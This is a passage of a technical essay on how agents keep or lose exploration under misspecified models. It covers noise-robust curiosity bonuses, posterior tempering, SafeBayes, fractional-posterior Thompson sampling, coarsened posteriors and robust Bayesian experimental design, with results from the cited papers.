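A poor approximation to the posterior can also stop an agent's apparent uncertainty from falling to zero. Agents often approximate their uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. On pure noise, the networks should all converge to the same average, but they won't if each one sees different examples and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards every example. If the noise has variance 1, each prediction keeps varying around the average with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the disagreement never disappears. Burda and colleagues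 note that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model class or hidden information can cause the same problem as real randomness.

Even an agent that calculates information gain correctly can make bad choices by following it, because the measure doesn't include the harm the agent may suffer while getting the information. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, a 2025 paper on exploration and world models, the agent that sought only information gain discovered the most states in a simulated playground, but it often slipped into lava while learning how slippery the ice was.

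### Bonuses that allow for noise

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed solution to the noisy TV problem was to reward the agent when its prediction errors shrink over time. A later approach measured errors only on features the agent could affect, but this fails if the agent holds the television's remote control.

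Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to rewarding progress with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the first network's errors were before its latest update. The bonus is this estimated old error minus the new error, on a logarithmic scale. Once the first network has learned what it can about a noisy television, the two errors are equal on average, so the bonus is about zero.

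Hou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
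| Disagreement among several networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least from noise, but disagreement did much better without noise. The difference between the two with noise is also uncertain, because coverage under learning progress had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across runs.

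The method's lead was clearer in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. It reached more of them than any other method under both kinds of noise, with 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when an idle action brought up random photographs. Without noise, a rival method narrowly came first by reaching 1,276. When Hou and colleagues added noise to the video game Space Invaders, the score under learning progress fell by 3.9 per cent, while the score of the method that had done best without noise fell to zero.

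Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their bonus is at least proportional to information gain and that the two reach zero together. They call this relationship monotone, but the theorem allows a large bonus for a small gain.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) instead subtracts from the prediction error an estimate of the error that will remain once the model has finished learning. Suppose a television causes an average error of 0.8 that will never shrink, and an unexplored corridor causes an error of 0.5 that will fall to zero. A bonus equal to the error sends the agent to the television. After the subtraction, the bonus is 0 at the television and 0.5 in the corridor, so the agent goes to the corridor. In a small grid world with both random and learnable parts, the method produced a more accurate model in less time than bonuses based on prediction error,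 visit counts or a fixed random network. Bhaskara and Wang limited the study to methods that use a single model, so they did not compare it with disagreement among several networks.

They point out that the subtracted error includes whatever the agent's model cannot learn, even if a better model could. They regard this as an efficient use of limited capacity. But an agent with a poor model then stops seeking the very observations its model cannot explain, so a remedy for endless exploration can make exploration stop too early.

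Two other papers offer less evidence. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent visited every state of a 256 × 256 grid that contained a noisy region. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) argues that its bonus should ignore pure noise, but leaves a test with lasting noise to future work. The moving butterflies in its experiments disappear as the agent catches them, so no random movement remains to distract it.

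### How to recognise justified exploration

An observer could test the seller's models by sorting its data by price. If one model were true, the data from both outer prices would favour it on average. Instead, the data from each outer price favour the model that recommends the other price. With σ at 1, the seller would need about 44 years at one price for this effect to reach twice its chance variation. Comparing profits with the models' predictions is faster. After two years at price 1, the average profit has a standard error of about 0.7, and the nearer prediction is 1.7 away. A later section considers whether the seller would run such a check itself.

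To test the assumption of the agent that expects drift, the observer could divide a long record of the risky option's payoffs into blocks of 100 rounds. The averages of neighbouring blocks should typically differ by about 0.8 if the drift has the assumed variance of 0.01 per round, and by about 0.14 if the world is constant. A few blocks may be enough to distinguish drift from a constant world, provided the agent observed the option in every round.

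An agent can look for signs of noise by checking whether more data improve its predictions of new observations. If it still has something to learn about a corridor, more visits will improve its predictions, whereas more coin flips stop helping once it knows the coin's bias. But errors that stop falling do not prove that the source is random. If a television generates its images by a complicated formula, they will seem random to an agent whose model cannot represent that formula. If a different model can predict the images, the agent was right that there was something to learn, but it could not have learned it by watching longer with its own model.

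With two copies of the task, the observer can also test exploration by its results. A shop with two similar branches could let one keep experimenting and fix the other's price. If demand really drifts, the fixed-price branch will gradually fall behind. In the seller's world, a branch fixed at the middle price would earn 1 more per year than the branch that experiments. The comparison has to run at least as long as the agent's planning horizon, because exploration with late benefits looks wasteful until they arrive.

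## Does tempering the posterior help?

Tempering helps an agent whose posterior narrows too fast, because it makes each observation count for less. It also makes the influence of a bad prior last longer, and it does not change which of several wrong models fits the data best.

### Making each observation count for less

An agent forms a *tempered posterior* by raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. With α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with α = 0 the agent never learns. The power multiplies the log-likelihood by α, so n observations count as αn. For example, if a treatment succeeds 60 times and fails 40 times, an agent with α = 0.25 updates as if it had seen 15 successes and 10 failures. The observed success rate is still 60 per cent, but the agent is less sure that the true rate is close to that.

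A review by Jewson (2026), *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, describes a justification for such updates that does not require a true model. The ordinary posterior minimises the sum of two penalties, one for how badly the agent's hypotheses fit the data on average and one for how far its beliefs have moved from the prior. Tempering gives the first penalty less weight.

Tempering can exactly repair the earlier example in which an agent assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 3. The variance of the tempered posterior is about 1/(αnV), and the variance of the estimate across datasets is J/(nV²). The two are equal when

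α = V/J,

which is 1/9 here. After 100 observations, the posterior standard deviation is then 0.3, the same as the typical error of the estimate. The agent's 95 per cent interval contains the true average about 95 per cent of the time, instead of 49 per cent.

Tempering also keeps the agent exploring. In the choice between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one worth 0.5, about 7 per cent of untempered agents estimate the risky option's value to be at least two posterior standard deviations below zero after 24 observations. With α = 1/9, fewer than 0.1 per cent do. Given the same data, an agent whose untempered estimate is exactly two standard deviations below zero values perfect information at 0.0017 without tempering and at 0.091 with it, more than fifty times as much.

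In this example, however, tempering is the same as assuming a noise standard deviation of 3, so an agent that knew the right α could have corrected its model instead. For the same reason, tempering can correct the Thompson sampler that assumes slightly too little noise. If the sampler assumes 90 per cent of the true standard deviation, α = 0.81 removes the error.

Tempering is more useful when an agent can tell that its posterior is too narrow but not why. Even then, one value of α may not be enough. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 on one arm and 1 on another, and the agent assumes 1 for both. With α = 1/9, its posterior has the right width for the first arm but is three times too wide for the second. Jewson notes that a single α cannot in general give every parameter the right width, and cites methods that instead reshape the whole posterior to match the sandwich covariance.

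### A regression misled by its easiest data

The best-known experiments on tempering under a wrong model are in Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). Their agent predicts a number from a weighted sum of other variables. It can use up to 50 variables, or up to 100 in a second version, but only the first four affect that number, each with a weight of 0.1. The agent's prior covers every possible count of included variables, from none to the maximum, and favours fewer.

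The agent assumes that the noise has the same variance for every data point. In fact, a coin toss determines whether each point is noisy or "easy". At an easy point, all the variables and the outcome are zero. At a noisy point, the noise variance is 1/20, so the average variance is 1/40. The correct weights are on the agent's list, and the hypothesis that combines them with a noise variance of 1/40 is the closest model.

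Ordinary Bayesian updating did very well when the model was correct, with a noise variance of 1/40 at every point. When the data included the easy points, it gave most of its probability to hypotheses with far too many variables and predicted badly. It was also overconfident, with a larger squared error than it predicted. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed more data with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited number of variables, but do not prove this.

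A short calculation shows how easy points can do so much damage. Suppose the agent fits 40 useless variables to 100 points. If the model is correct, about 60 per cent of the squared error remains, and the log-likelihood of the best fit rises by about 26 nats. If half of the points are easy, the 40 variables have only 50 noisy points to fit, so about 20 per cent of the squared error remains. The log-likelihood then rises by about 80 nats, because a hypothesis that leaves so little error can include a very low noise level, which the easy points seem to support. This gain can outweigh the penalty that Bayes' rule imposes on complicated hypotheses.

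Tempering scales this gain down. By the formula above, the right α is 0.5 for the weights and 0.4 for the noise variance, so even here no single value is exactly right for both. In a simpler illustration with 100 data points, Grünwald and van Ommen's proposed method for choosing α gave about 0.4.

In the main experiments, tempered agents predicted far better than ordinary ones when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. With the easy points, tempered agents needed about twice as much data as with the correct model to reach the same accuracy. This is about the best possible, since half of the points carry almost no information. AIC, BIC and cross-validation, three widely used alternatives, also had serious problems in this setting.

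Grünwald and van Ommen call their setting "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to see whether the same thing happens with real data. Their agents also receive data passively, so the experiments don't test whether tempering improves decisions about when to stop exploring.

### How SafeBayes chooses α

Grünwald and van Ommen choose α with a method called *SafeBayes*, which tests each candidate value on the data in the order they arrived:

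1. List the candidate values. The experiments use 25, from 1 down to 1/256, each about 21 per cent smaller than the one before.
2. For one candidate, calculate the tempered posterior from the data before the next observation.
3. Take the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis gave to that observation, and average these losses over the tempered posterior.
4. Repeat for every observation and add up the results.
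5. Do the same for the other candidates and choose the α with the lowest total.

Step 3 differs from the usual Bayesian score, which averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose an agent thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The usual score averages these to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats on any flip. Step 3 instead averages the two hypotheses' separate losses, which gives 0.714. The two scores are equal when the hypotheses assign the same probability to the observation, so SafeBayes penalises an agent that spreads its probability over hypotheses that disagree.

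This penalty matters because a mixture of bad hypotheses can predict well as a whole, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. In their experiments, choosing α by the usual score gave values near 1, which did not fix the problem.

A theorem guarantees that with SafeBayes, the agent's beliefs, averaged over all steps so far, concentrate on the closest model. The theorem requires a prior that puts enough probability near that model and a limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give to an observation. Normal noise violates the second condition, so the theorem does not cover the regression experiments.

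SafeBayes chooses α for good predictions, and that α can differ from the one that gives the posterior the right width. In the example with a noise standard deviation of 3, the right width requires α = 1/9, but the α with the lowest expected SafeBayes total is about 1/3 after 100 observations and 1 after about 4,000. With that much data, tempering hardly changes the agent's estimate, but the wider posterior still adds to the average loss. An agent using SafeBayes here would therefore end up with an untempered posterior a third of the correct width.

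The method also doesn't help choose α when the coin is fair and the hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6. Both hypotheses have an expected loss of 0.714 nats per flip, so the agent's expected total loss is the same for every α, and which α is selected depends on chance.

More generally, predictions are a poor guide to α because, with plenty of data and a fixed α, the tempered and ordinary posteriors usually both concentrate on the closest model and give almost the same predictions. After 100 observations in the noise example, the agent's forecast of the next payoff has a standard deviation of 1.005 if α is 1 and 1.04 if α is 1/9, while the true standard deviation is 3. Tempering corrects the agent's uncertainty about the average payoff but not its forecasts of single payoffs. In the regression, tempering improves predictions because the agent has many weights to estimate from few data, so its posterior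 is still far from concentrated.

Jewson lists several other rules for choosing α, which Wu and Martin reviewed and compared in 2023. Some are designed specifically to produce intervals that contain the right answer as often as they should. In the noise example, the agent could do this by comparing the spread of its payoffs with the spread it assumed. With 24 payoffs, its estimate of the variance would typically be off by about 30 per cent, which is accurate enough to show that something is wrong.

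But an agent needs data before it can choose α in this way. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) build an information measure on such posteriors in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*. They point out that very few rules for choosing α suit experimental design, which starts without data. An agent deciding whether to try an unfamiliar option for the first time has the same difficulty.

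### Thompson sampling with a tempered posterior

A Thompson sampler can draw its hypotheses from a tempered posterior, which makes it explore more. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors*, using two arms that succeed 60 and 58 per cent of the time. The agents started with a flat prior and played 5,000 rounds. Always choosing the worse arm would give a regret of 100.

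When α fell from 1 to 0.25, mean regret over 2,000 runs rose from 27.2 to 33.7, but the 95th percentile of regret fell from 81.9 to 58.9. The untempered agent did better in about 80 per cent of runs. In the rest, it did worse because early bad luck made the worse arm look better, and it then explored too little to correct the mistake. The agents' model was correct in these runs, so tempering protected them against bad luck rather than misspecification.

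Jaiswal and colleagues also ran agents with informative priors. The table compares the agents' mean regret over at least 200 runs. Regret is not comparable across rows because the arms and priors differ.

| Prior | Mean regret, α = 1 | Mean regret, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 27.2 | 33.7 |
| Worth 100 observations per arm, favours the better arm | about 22 | about 22 |
| Worth 100 observations per arm, favours the worse arm | 36.7 | 51.2 |
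| Each arm is either good or bad, with 80% on the wrong answer | 34.9 | 80.4 |
| Bell curve on the log-odds of success, ranks the arms in the wrong order | 28.9 | 51.4 |

Tempering raised mean regret in all three cases with a misleading prior. In the fourth row, the agent has to reverse its belief about whether the best arm is good, and the number of observations this takes grows in proportion to 1/α.

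The worst runs still improved in the third row, where moderate tempering lowered the 95th percentile from 89.3 to about 74. With a flat prior, it fell further, from 88.3 to about 55. Tempering therefore protects against unlucky early results even when the prior is misleading, but less than with a flat prior. With a prior that favoured the better arm, the 95th percentile fell from 59.2 to 41.2 without making the average worse.

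The benefit can disappear when there are many arms. In a test with eight arms, two were nearly equal and six were clearly worse. Tempering lowered the 95th percentile, across agents, of pulls of the runner-up from 14,529 to 10,782 out of 20,000 rounds. But the tempered agents also pulled the six bad arms more often, so the 95th percentile of their total regret rose.

Based on these experiments, Jaiswal and colleagues recommend an α between 0.2 and 0.5 if avoiding a very bad run matters more than average performance, and an α near 1 if average performance matters more and nobody has checked the prior. Values of 0.1 or below gave no further protection against very bad runs and reduced average performance further.

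They also prove that the regret of tempered Thompson sampling grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds when the gaps between arms are fixed. The proof covers many kinds of priors but assumes that the rewards come from the agent's family of models. It does not show that tempering improves on the ordinary algorithm. The bound is inversely proportional to (1 − α) times the smaller of 2α and 1 − α, so it is 44 times as large at α = 0.9 as at α = 1/3 and becomes infinite at α = 1. In the experiments, agents with α close to 1 performed much like the ordinary ones, so this growth comes from the method of proof.

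### Why more unknowns call for more tempering

In a *linear bandit*, each action is a list of d numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Earlier proofs of good regret bounds for Thompson sampling in this problem required artificially widening the posterior. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) show in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* that this widening is a form of tempering.

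When the posterior is a bell curve and the data outweigh the prior, tempering multiplies its variance by 1/α. Setting α to 1/d multiplies the variance by d and the standard deviation by √d, so tempering gives the same algorithm as widening the posterior by hand. The proof relies on the extra width because the agent must sometimes draw weights that make the best action look at least as good as it is. Without tempering, such draws can become very unlikely as d grows, and the regret bound grows exponentially with d. With α near 1/d, they keep a constant probability, and regret over T rounds is at most proportional to d^(3/2)√T log T.

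The extra exploration can increase regret. A second theorem in the paper shows that with α near 1/d, regret can grow as fast as d^(3/2)√T, whereas the best possible rate for any algorithm is d√T. With 25 unknown weights, the first rate is 5 times the second, ignoring constants.

The paper assumes that the rewards come from the agent's model with some true set of weights, so it doesn't address wrong models. It gives a reason to temper when there are many unknowns, but no evidence that α near 1/d suits an agent whose model is wrong.

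### Bad priors and wrong models under tempering

The misleading priors in the table did more harm under tempering because tempering discounts the data and leaves the prior at full strength. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, a prior worth n₀ observations dominates for about n₀/α rounds. The confident agent in the earlier section, which expected a reward of −1 from a risky option, needed more than 16 observations averaging +1 to change its mind. With α = 1/9, it would need more than 144 such observations.

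Tempering can also discourage an agent from collecting its first observation. Before any data arrive, the tempered and ordinary posteriors both equal the prior, so perfect information has the same value under both. But a single noisy observation is worth less to an agent that discounts it. In the first section's example, the first observation was worth 0.28, but an agent that uses α = 1/9 and treats the discount as extra noise values it at 0.13. That value is correct if the noise has a standard deviation of 3, but too low if the standard deviation is 1.

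When the agent chooses between wrong models, tempering multiplies the average change in the log-odds by α but keeps its sign. A passive learner with a fixed list of models therefore still becomes certain of the closest one, but more slowly. The delay can help. With the fair coin and hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.6, the typical log-odds after 100 flips are 0.45 if α is 1/9, compared with about 4 if α is 1. The tempered agent is then only about 61 per cent sure of one hypothesis and correctly refuses to pay 0.05 to bet on the next flip. But after 8,100 flips it is as confident as an agent with α = 1 is after 100.

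Tempering also leaves the three regimes of Thompson sampling with two wrong models unchanged, because it weakens the evidence from both arms equally. In the self-defeating example, the agent still pulls the better arm 75 per cent of the time. In the self-confirming example with models V and G, the balance point is still an 80 per cent probability for V.

Tempering can even make the wrong outcome more likely. It protects an agent from being misled by chance by weakening the effect of the data, but the greedy agent in that example tries the better arm only if chance raises its odds against V 4.5-fold. Without tempering, this happens to at most 1 agent in 4.5. With α = 1/2, the untempered odds would have to rise by a factor of 4.5², or about 20, so at least 95 per cent of agents never try the better arm. With α = 1/9, the factor is 4.5⁹, and fewer than one agent in 750,000 ever tries it.

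Tempering also cannot give positive probability to a hypothesis whose prior probability is zero. It does not help AIXI overcome the dogmatic prior either, because an agent that acts on that prior gets no evidence about the imagined punishment.

### A ceiling on the sample size

With a fixed α, the effective sample size αn still grows without limit, so the agent eventually becomes as certain as before. *Coarsened posteriors*, a method of Miller and Dunson (2018), can prevent this. As Jewson describes it, an agent using the method updates on the event that data from its model are close to the data it saw, rather than on the exact data.

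A simple version shows why this limits certainty. Suppose an agent estimates an average from n payoffs with noise of variance 1. It believes that some unknown flaw in the data or the model has also shifted the average payoff by an error of variance 1/c. The average it observes then varies around the true one with a variance of 1/n + 1/c, which is the same as if the agent had seen only

nc/(n + c)

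payoffs without the flaw. This is tempering with α = c/(n + c), so α shrinks as data accumulate. With c = 100, a hundred payoffs count as 50 and ten thousand count as 99. The effective number never reaches 100, so the data alone can never bring the agent's standard deviation below 0.1, a tenth of the noise.

Whether this keeps the agent exploring depends on how close the options are. If the risky option leads the safe one by 0.5, perfect information is worth about 0.000000005 a round at the ceiling, and the agent stops exploring, as before. If it leads by 0.1, perfect information remains worth about 0.008 a round, however much data the agent collects. An agent that will make the same choice a million times values that information at about 8,000.

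More of the same data cannot give the agent that value. After 1,000 payoffs, with the risky option ahead by 0.1, the agent values perfect information at 0.0095 a round. But an unlimited number of further payoffs would be worth only about 0.000007 a round, because they would not reduce the possible error of 0.1. An agent that compares the cost of testing with the value of perfect information would therefore keep testing for almost no gain, whereas it would stop if it used the value of the data it can actually get.

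The agent that expects a constant world to drift has a similar ceiling on its certainty, but its estimate never settles because it gives old payoffs less and less weight. The coarsened agent weights every payoff equally, so its estimate keeps improving if the payoffs contain no flaw, even though it never becomes more certain.

A coarsened agent with a wrong list of models also stays uncertain, but it does not necessarily act better. When a coin lands heads 52 per cent of the time and the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.6, its log-odds in favour of 0.6 settle at about 1.6 if c is 100. The agent stays about 83 per cent sure of 0.6 and keeps betting on heads, which loses 0.01 a round on average. It values perfect information at about 0.066 a round for ever, although no number of flips will change its bet.

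To set c, the agent has to judge how large an error might remain after unlimited data. Suppose a shop tests a product on volunteers whose average spending may differ from that of ordinary customers by about 0.1. A ceiling of 100 then correctly describes the shop's uncertainty, and the remaining value is what the shop could gain by testing the product on ordinary customers.

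## Do robust losses and worst-case information measures do better?

Robust losses can keep a few corrupted observations from ending exploration, which tempering only partly prevents. Worst-case information measures are less useful for this purpose because they lower the value of every observation and can make an agent stop sooner. Most of the evidence comes from Bayesian experimental design, where the experimenter uses a model both to choose the measurement with the highest expected information gain and to interpret the result. Tempering changes only the interpretation, so a wrong model still leads the experimenter to collect the wrong data.

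### When a wrong model chooses the data

Suppose the average response of a machine at setting x is x², for settings between 0 and 1, but the experimenter assumes a straight line. Under that model, the expected information gain is always highest at one end of the range, because measurements at the ends determine a line best. The experimenter therefore measures only at 0 and 1, where the average responses are 0 and 1, and settles on the line y = x. This line fits the data perfectly, but at x = 0.5 it predicts 0.5 when the true average is 0.25. Its mean squared error over the whole range is 0.033. Measurements at random settings would give the line y = x − 1/6, whose error is only 0.0056.

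In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of damage. They fitted straight lines to data from quadratic curves in 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each. Choosing the measurements by expected information gain led to worse predictions than choosing them at random. When the model included a quadratic term, the same method learned faster than random sampling, and both ended with the same accuracy. The damage also grew with the KL divergence between the truth and the closest model.

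They found the same pattern in a simulated study of preferences, where people chose between a gamble and no change. The model assumed that people maximise expected utility, but the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes such choices better. Over 100 questions, the adaptive method again predicted choices less well than random questions did.

In the straight-line case, the expected gain depends on the settings and the assumed noise but not on the measured responses. Sloman and colleagues point out that the experimenter could therefore choose the whole sequence of settings in advance. So an experimenter who stops when the expected gain falls below a fixed threshold will stop after the same number of measurements whatever the results are.

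Adaptive sampling lost its disadvantage when the model assumed more noise. With an assumed standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the true 100, adaptive and random sampling ended with almost the same score, and the highest KL divergence from the truth fell from 4.44 to 1.85. Sloman and colleagues found nearly the same improvement when they kept the settings chosen under the lower assumed noise, so the choice of settings explains little of it. Some of the improvement comes from the scoring, which uses the negative log-probability of new data. When the assumed standard deviation is ten times larger, the penalty for the same error in the average is a hundred times smaller. The fitted line could therefore be almost as wrong as before and still score well relative to the best line.

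### Where the prediction error comes from

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the mean squared error of a model's predictions into three parts. The first is the error of the best model in the class, which no data can reduce. The second is the distance between that model and the one the experimenter learned. The third is twice the average product of these two errors, which is positive if they tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to cancel. For example, if the best model is 1 too high at some setting, the learned model's squared error there is 4 if it is 1 higher still and 0 if it is 1 lower than the best model.

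For the line y = x in the example above, the first part is 0.0056 and the second is 0.0278, so most of the error comes from the choice of settings. The last part is zero, as it always is when the model class contains all straight lines.

The paper also proves a bound on the total error. The bound is proportional to the largest ratio between how often a setting occurs in use and how often it occurs in the experiment, so it is large when the experiment rarely measures a setting that is common in use. The bound requires every setting to have some chance of selection, so it does not cover an experiment that measures only at the ends. It is also loose. With responses between −1 and 1, a thousand hypotheses, 100 measurements and 95 per cent confidence, the term for limited data alone is at least 4.2, although no squared error can exceed 4.

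Based on this analysis, Tang and colleagues proposed a rule called R-IDeA, which multiplies a measurement's expected information gain by two factors. The first factor is larger if the measurement makes the collected settings more like those in which people will use the model. The second factor is larger where the model's current predictions disagree with those of another model, trained to fit the data while differing from the current one. This second factor is meant to find settings where errors are likely to cancel.

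R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three of the paper's tests with wrong models. The tests were fitting a line to a quadratic curve, locating sources of sound, and choosing when to take blood samples to learn how a drug moves through the body. In the second and third tests, R-IDeA chose the least representative settings of any method, so representativeness can't explain its lead there. Cancelling errors can't directly explain its lead in the first test, because the last part of the error is zero for every line.

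The advantage also did not extend to other kinds of misspecification. When Barlas and colleagues tested R-IDeA on a drug problem with corrupted data or the wrong noise distribution, its error was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it out of the main plot. R-IDeA would also be difficult for an exploring agent to use, because it requires specifying in advance which situations the agent will have to make predictions about.

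### Giving suspicious data less weight

Tempering discounts all data equally. A generalised posterior can discount some observations more than others, because a chosen loss replaces the negative log-likelihood. Barlas and colleagues mainly use a loss called weighted score matching. Score matching selects parameters for which the slope of the model's log-density, as a function of the data, is close to the slope under the true process. The weighted version multiplies each observation's loss by a number proportional to

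1/(1 + d²/c²),

where d is the distance between the observation and a central value, such as the agent's forecast, and c is a width. An observation three widths away gets a tenth of the full weight. One that is ten widths away pulls the estimate no more than a fifth as hard as one that is a single width away, whereas under an ordinary normal model it pulls ten times as hard.

This can greatly affect when an agent stops exploring. Suppose an agent has a safe option worth 0 and a prior for the risky option with mean 0 and variance 1. After nine payoffs that average 0.5, it estimates the risky option at 0.45. Faulty equipment then records a payoff of −20. The ordinary agent's estimate drops to −1.41, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and it values perfect information at about 0.0000001, so it gives up the better option. With α = 1/9, the estimate is −0.82 and perfect information is worth 0.04.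 This agent may keep testing, but it also prefers the wrong option. If c is the standard deviation of the agent's forecast, the weighted loss gives the faulty payoff about 1/380 of the full weight, and the estimate falls only from 0.45 to 0.44.

The same protection can make a bad prior harder to correct, because the agent measures d from its own forecast. The agent in the earlier example is confident, with a standard deviation of 0.25, that a risky option pays −1. If payoffs have noise of variance 1, a payoff of +1 initially gets only about a fifth of the weight of a payoff of −1. Barlas and colleagues found this problem in a regression test with a prior deliberately set far from the truth. When c was set from the agent's forecast, the agent learned more slowly and predicted worse than with ordinary Bayes. They replaced this with a width that starts large and shrinks on a fixed schedule,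 which often did better than ordinary Bayes. The user must choose three settings for the schedule.

The agent also chooses its measurements differently. Ordinary expected information gain weights each possible outcome by its probability under the model. The *Gibbs expected information gain* instead weights each outcome by how well it fits the loss, and averages how far the generalised posterior would move from the prior. Outcomes that look like corrupted data therefore have little influence on which measurement the agent chooses. The measure falls to zero as the learning rate, which plays the role of α, falls to zero.

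In the paper's most relevant experiment, an agent had to find two hidden objects in a plane by measuring signal strength at 30 points. In an example with corrupted data, the ordinary agent explored too little of the plane and failed to find both objects. The robust agent, with a learning rate of 0.4, measured around both and located them. Across repeated runs, it also predicted better than the ordinary agent and better than an agent that used the generalised posterior but chose its measurements by ordinary information gain. This last comparison suggests that the robust agent's choice of measurements contributed to the improvement, along with its robust interpretation of the data.

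When the model was correct, the ordinary and robust agents performed similarly in the location task. In the drug problem, which allowed only five measurements, robustness slowed learning and the ordinary agent did better. When the noise distribution in the location task differed slightly from the one assumed, the ordinary agent still used the data effectively.

The experiments give the robust agents some help that a real agent would not have. In one version of the drug problem, half of the observations could be outliers, and Barlas and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.2 because they knew this. With tempering alone, predictions in that version got worse with more data, although larger learning rates improved them.

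### Predicting the data with a separate model

*Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2023) separates the two uses of the model more sharply. The experimenter still interprets the data with a generalised posterior, but predicts what data an experiment will produce with another distribution, the *designer distribution*. This distribution should be flexible enough to come closer to the truth than the working model. It does not have to help answer the experimenter's question, because nobody will fit it to the results.

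Their example is an experimenter who wants to describe a curve by a simple polynomial. The designer distribution can give every measured setting its own average response, with no assumed relation between settings. This model gives little information about the shape of the curve, but it allows for shapes the polynomial cannot produce.

The method can postpone stopping. For example, suppose an experimenter estimates an average with almost no prior information and assumes noise of variance 1, but uses a designer distribution with variance 9. After 100 observations, the expected squared error of the estimate is 0.01 under the working model and 0.09 under the designer distribution. One more observation reduces the error by about 0.0001 under the working model and 0.0009 under the designer distribution. If the experimenter values accuracy by squared error, the next observation is therefore nine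 times as valuable under the designer distribution.

The designer distribution does not guarantee accuracy where the experimenter never measures. Overstall and colleagues define the target of learning as the parameters that minimise the expected loss for the chosen settings. In the straight-line example, the target for an experiment that measures only at the ends is y = x, so an experimenter can estimate it perfectly and still be badly wrong in the middle.

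Barlas and colleagues object that the method lets an experimenter expect one kind of data while drawing conclusions as if another kind were likely. That inconsistency is deliberate, and it seems reasonable if the simple model is useful but known to be false. The harder requirement is that the designer distribution be closer to the truth than the working model is, because an experimenter who has not thought of a flaw in the working model may repeat it in the designer distribution.

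### A game against nature

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, instead suppose that the truth could be anything sufficiently close to the model. They describe a game in which the experimenter first chooses how to select measurements, then an opponent called nature chooses the data-generating process that makes the experiment least informative. The KL divergence of nature's process from the model must stay within a budget. With an unlimited budget, nature would make the data independent of the unknown parameter, and no experiment would provide any information about it.

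The tempered posterior follows from nature's best strategy. Let p(θ) be the prior, p(x|θ) the likelihood and ν(x) a distribution for the data that does not depend on θ. Nature minimises the information gain plus β times the divergence from the model, where a larger β corresponds to a smaller budget. It therefore wants a joint distribution close to p(θ)ν(x), under which the data reveal nothing, but also close to the model p(θ)p(x|θ). The best compromise is a geometric average of the two:

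q(θ, x) ∝ [p(θ)ν(x)]^(1−α) × [p(θ)p(x|θ)]^α, with α = β/(1 + β).

The prior appears in both brackets, so its powers add up to 1. The likelihood appears only in the second, so its power is α. Once the experimenter has seen x, ν(x) is a constant, so the posterior is proportional to p(θ)p(x|θ)^α. This is the tempered posterior, so tempering is the correct way to update if nature plays its best strategy.

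The information gain under this strategy, after adding the penalty for nature's departure from the model, is a quantity called *Sibson's α-mutual information*:

[α/(α − 1)] × ln ∫ [∫ p(θ)p(x|θ)^α dθ]^(1/α) dx.

It approaches the ordinary expected information gain as α approaches 1. Abdulsamad and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it falls to zero for every measurement as α approaches 0.

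For a normal mean with prior variance s² and noise variance σ², the integrals have a simple solution. Raising the likelihood to the power α gives a multiple of a normal density with variance σ²/α. Averaging over the prior adds s² to that variance, and the power 1/α then multiplies the sum by α, which gives αs² + σ². After collecting the constants, the outer integral equals (1 + αs²/σ²)^((α−1)/(2α)), and the robust gain is

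½ ln(1 + αs²/σ²).

This is the ordinary formula with the noise variance divided by α. If s² = σ² = 1 and α = 1/9, the correlation between the unknown mean and the observation is 0.71 under the model and 0.11 under nature's strategy. The strategy uses a budget of 0.36 nats.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on a straight-line model that assumed normal noise when the real noise had heavier tails. Lowering α from 1 to 0.056 reduced the typical error of the estimates by about a third with random settings, from 0.68 to 0.46, but by only 4 per cent with the best settings for each α, from 0.257 to 0.247. Choosing the best settings instead of random ones reduced the error much more, from 0.68 to 0.257 with α at 1.

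Robustness had a larger effect in a second test, which estimated the success rates of two versions of a product, A and B. The data varied more than the model assumed. With the best allocation of participants, the typical error fell from 0.106 at α = 1 to 0.071 at α = 0.115. However, the true rates came from the agent's own prior. Tempering gives the prior more influence, so this test favours tempering and doesn't measure how well it works when the prior is also wrong.

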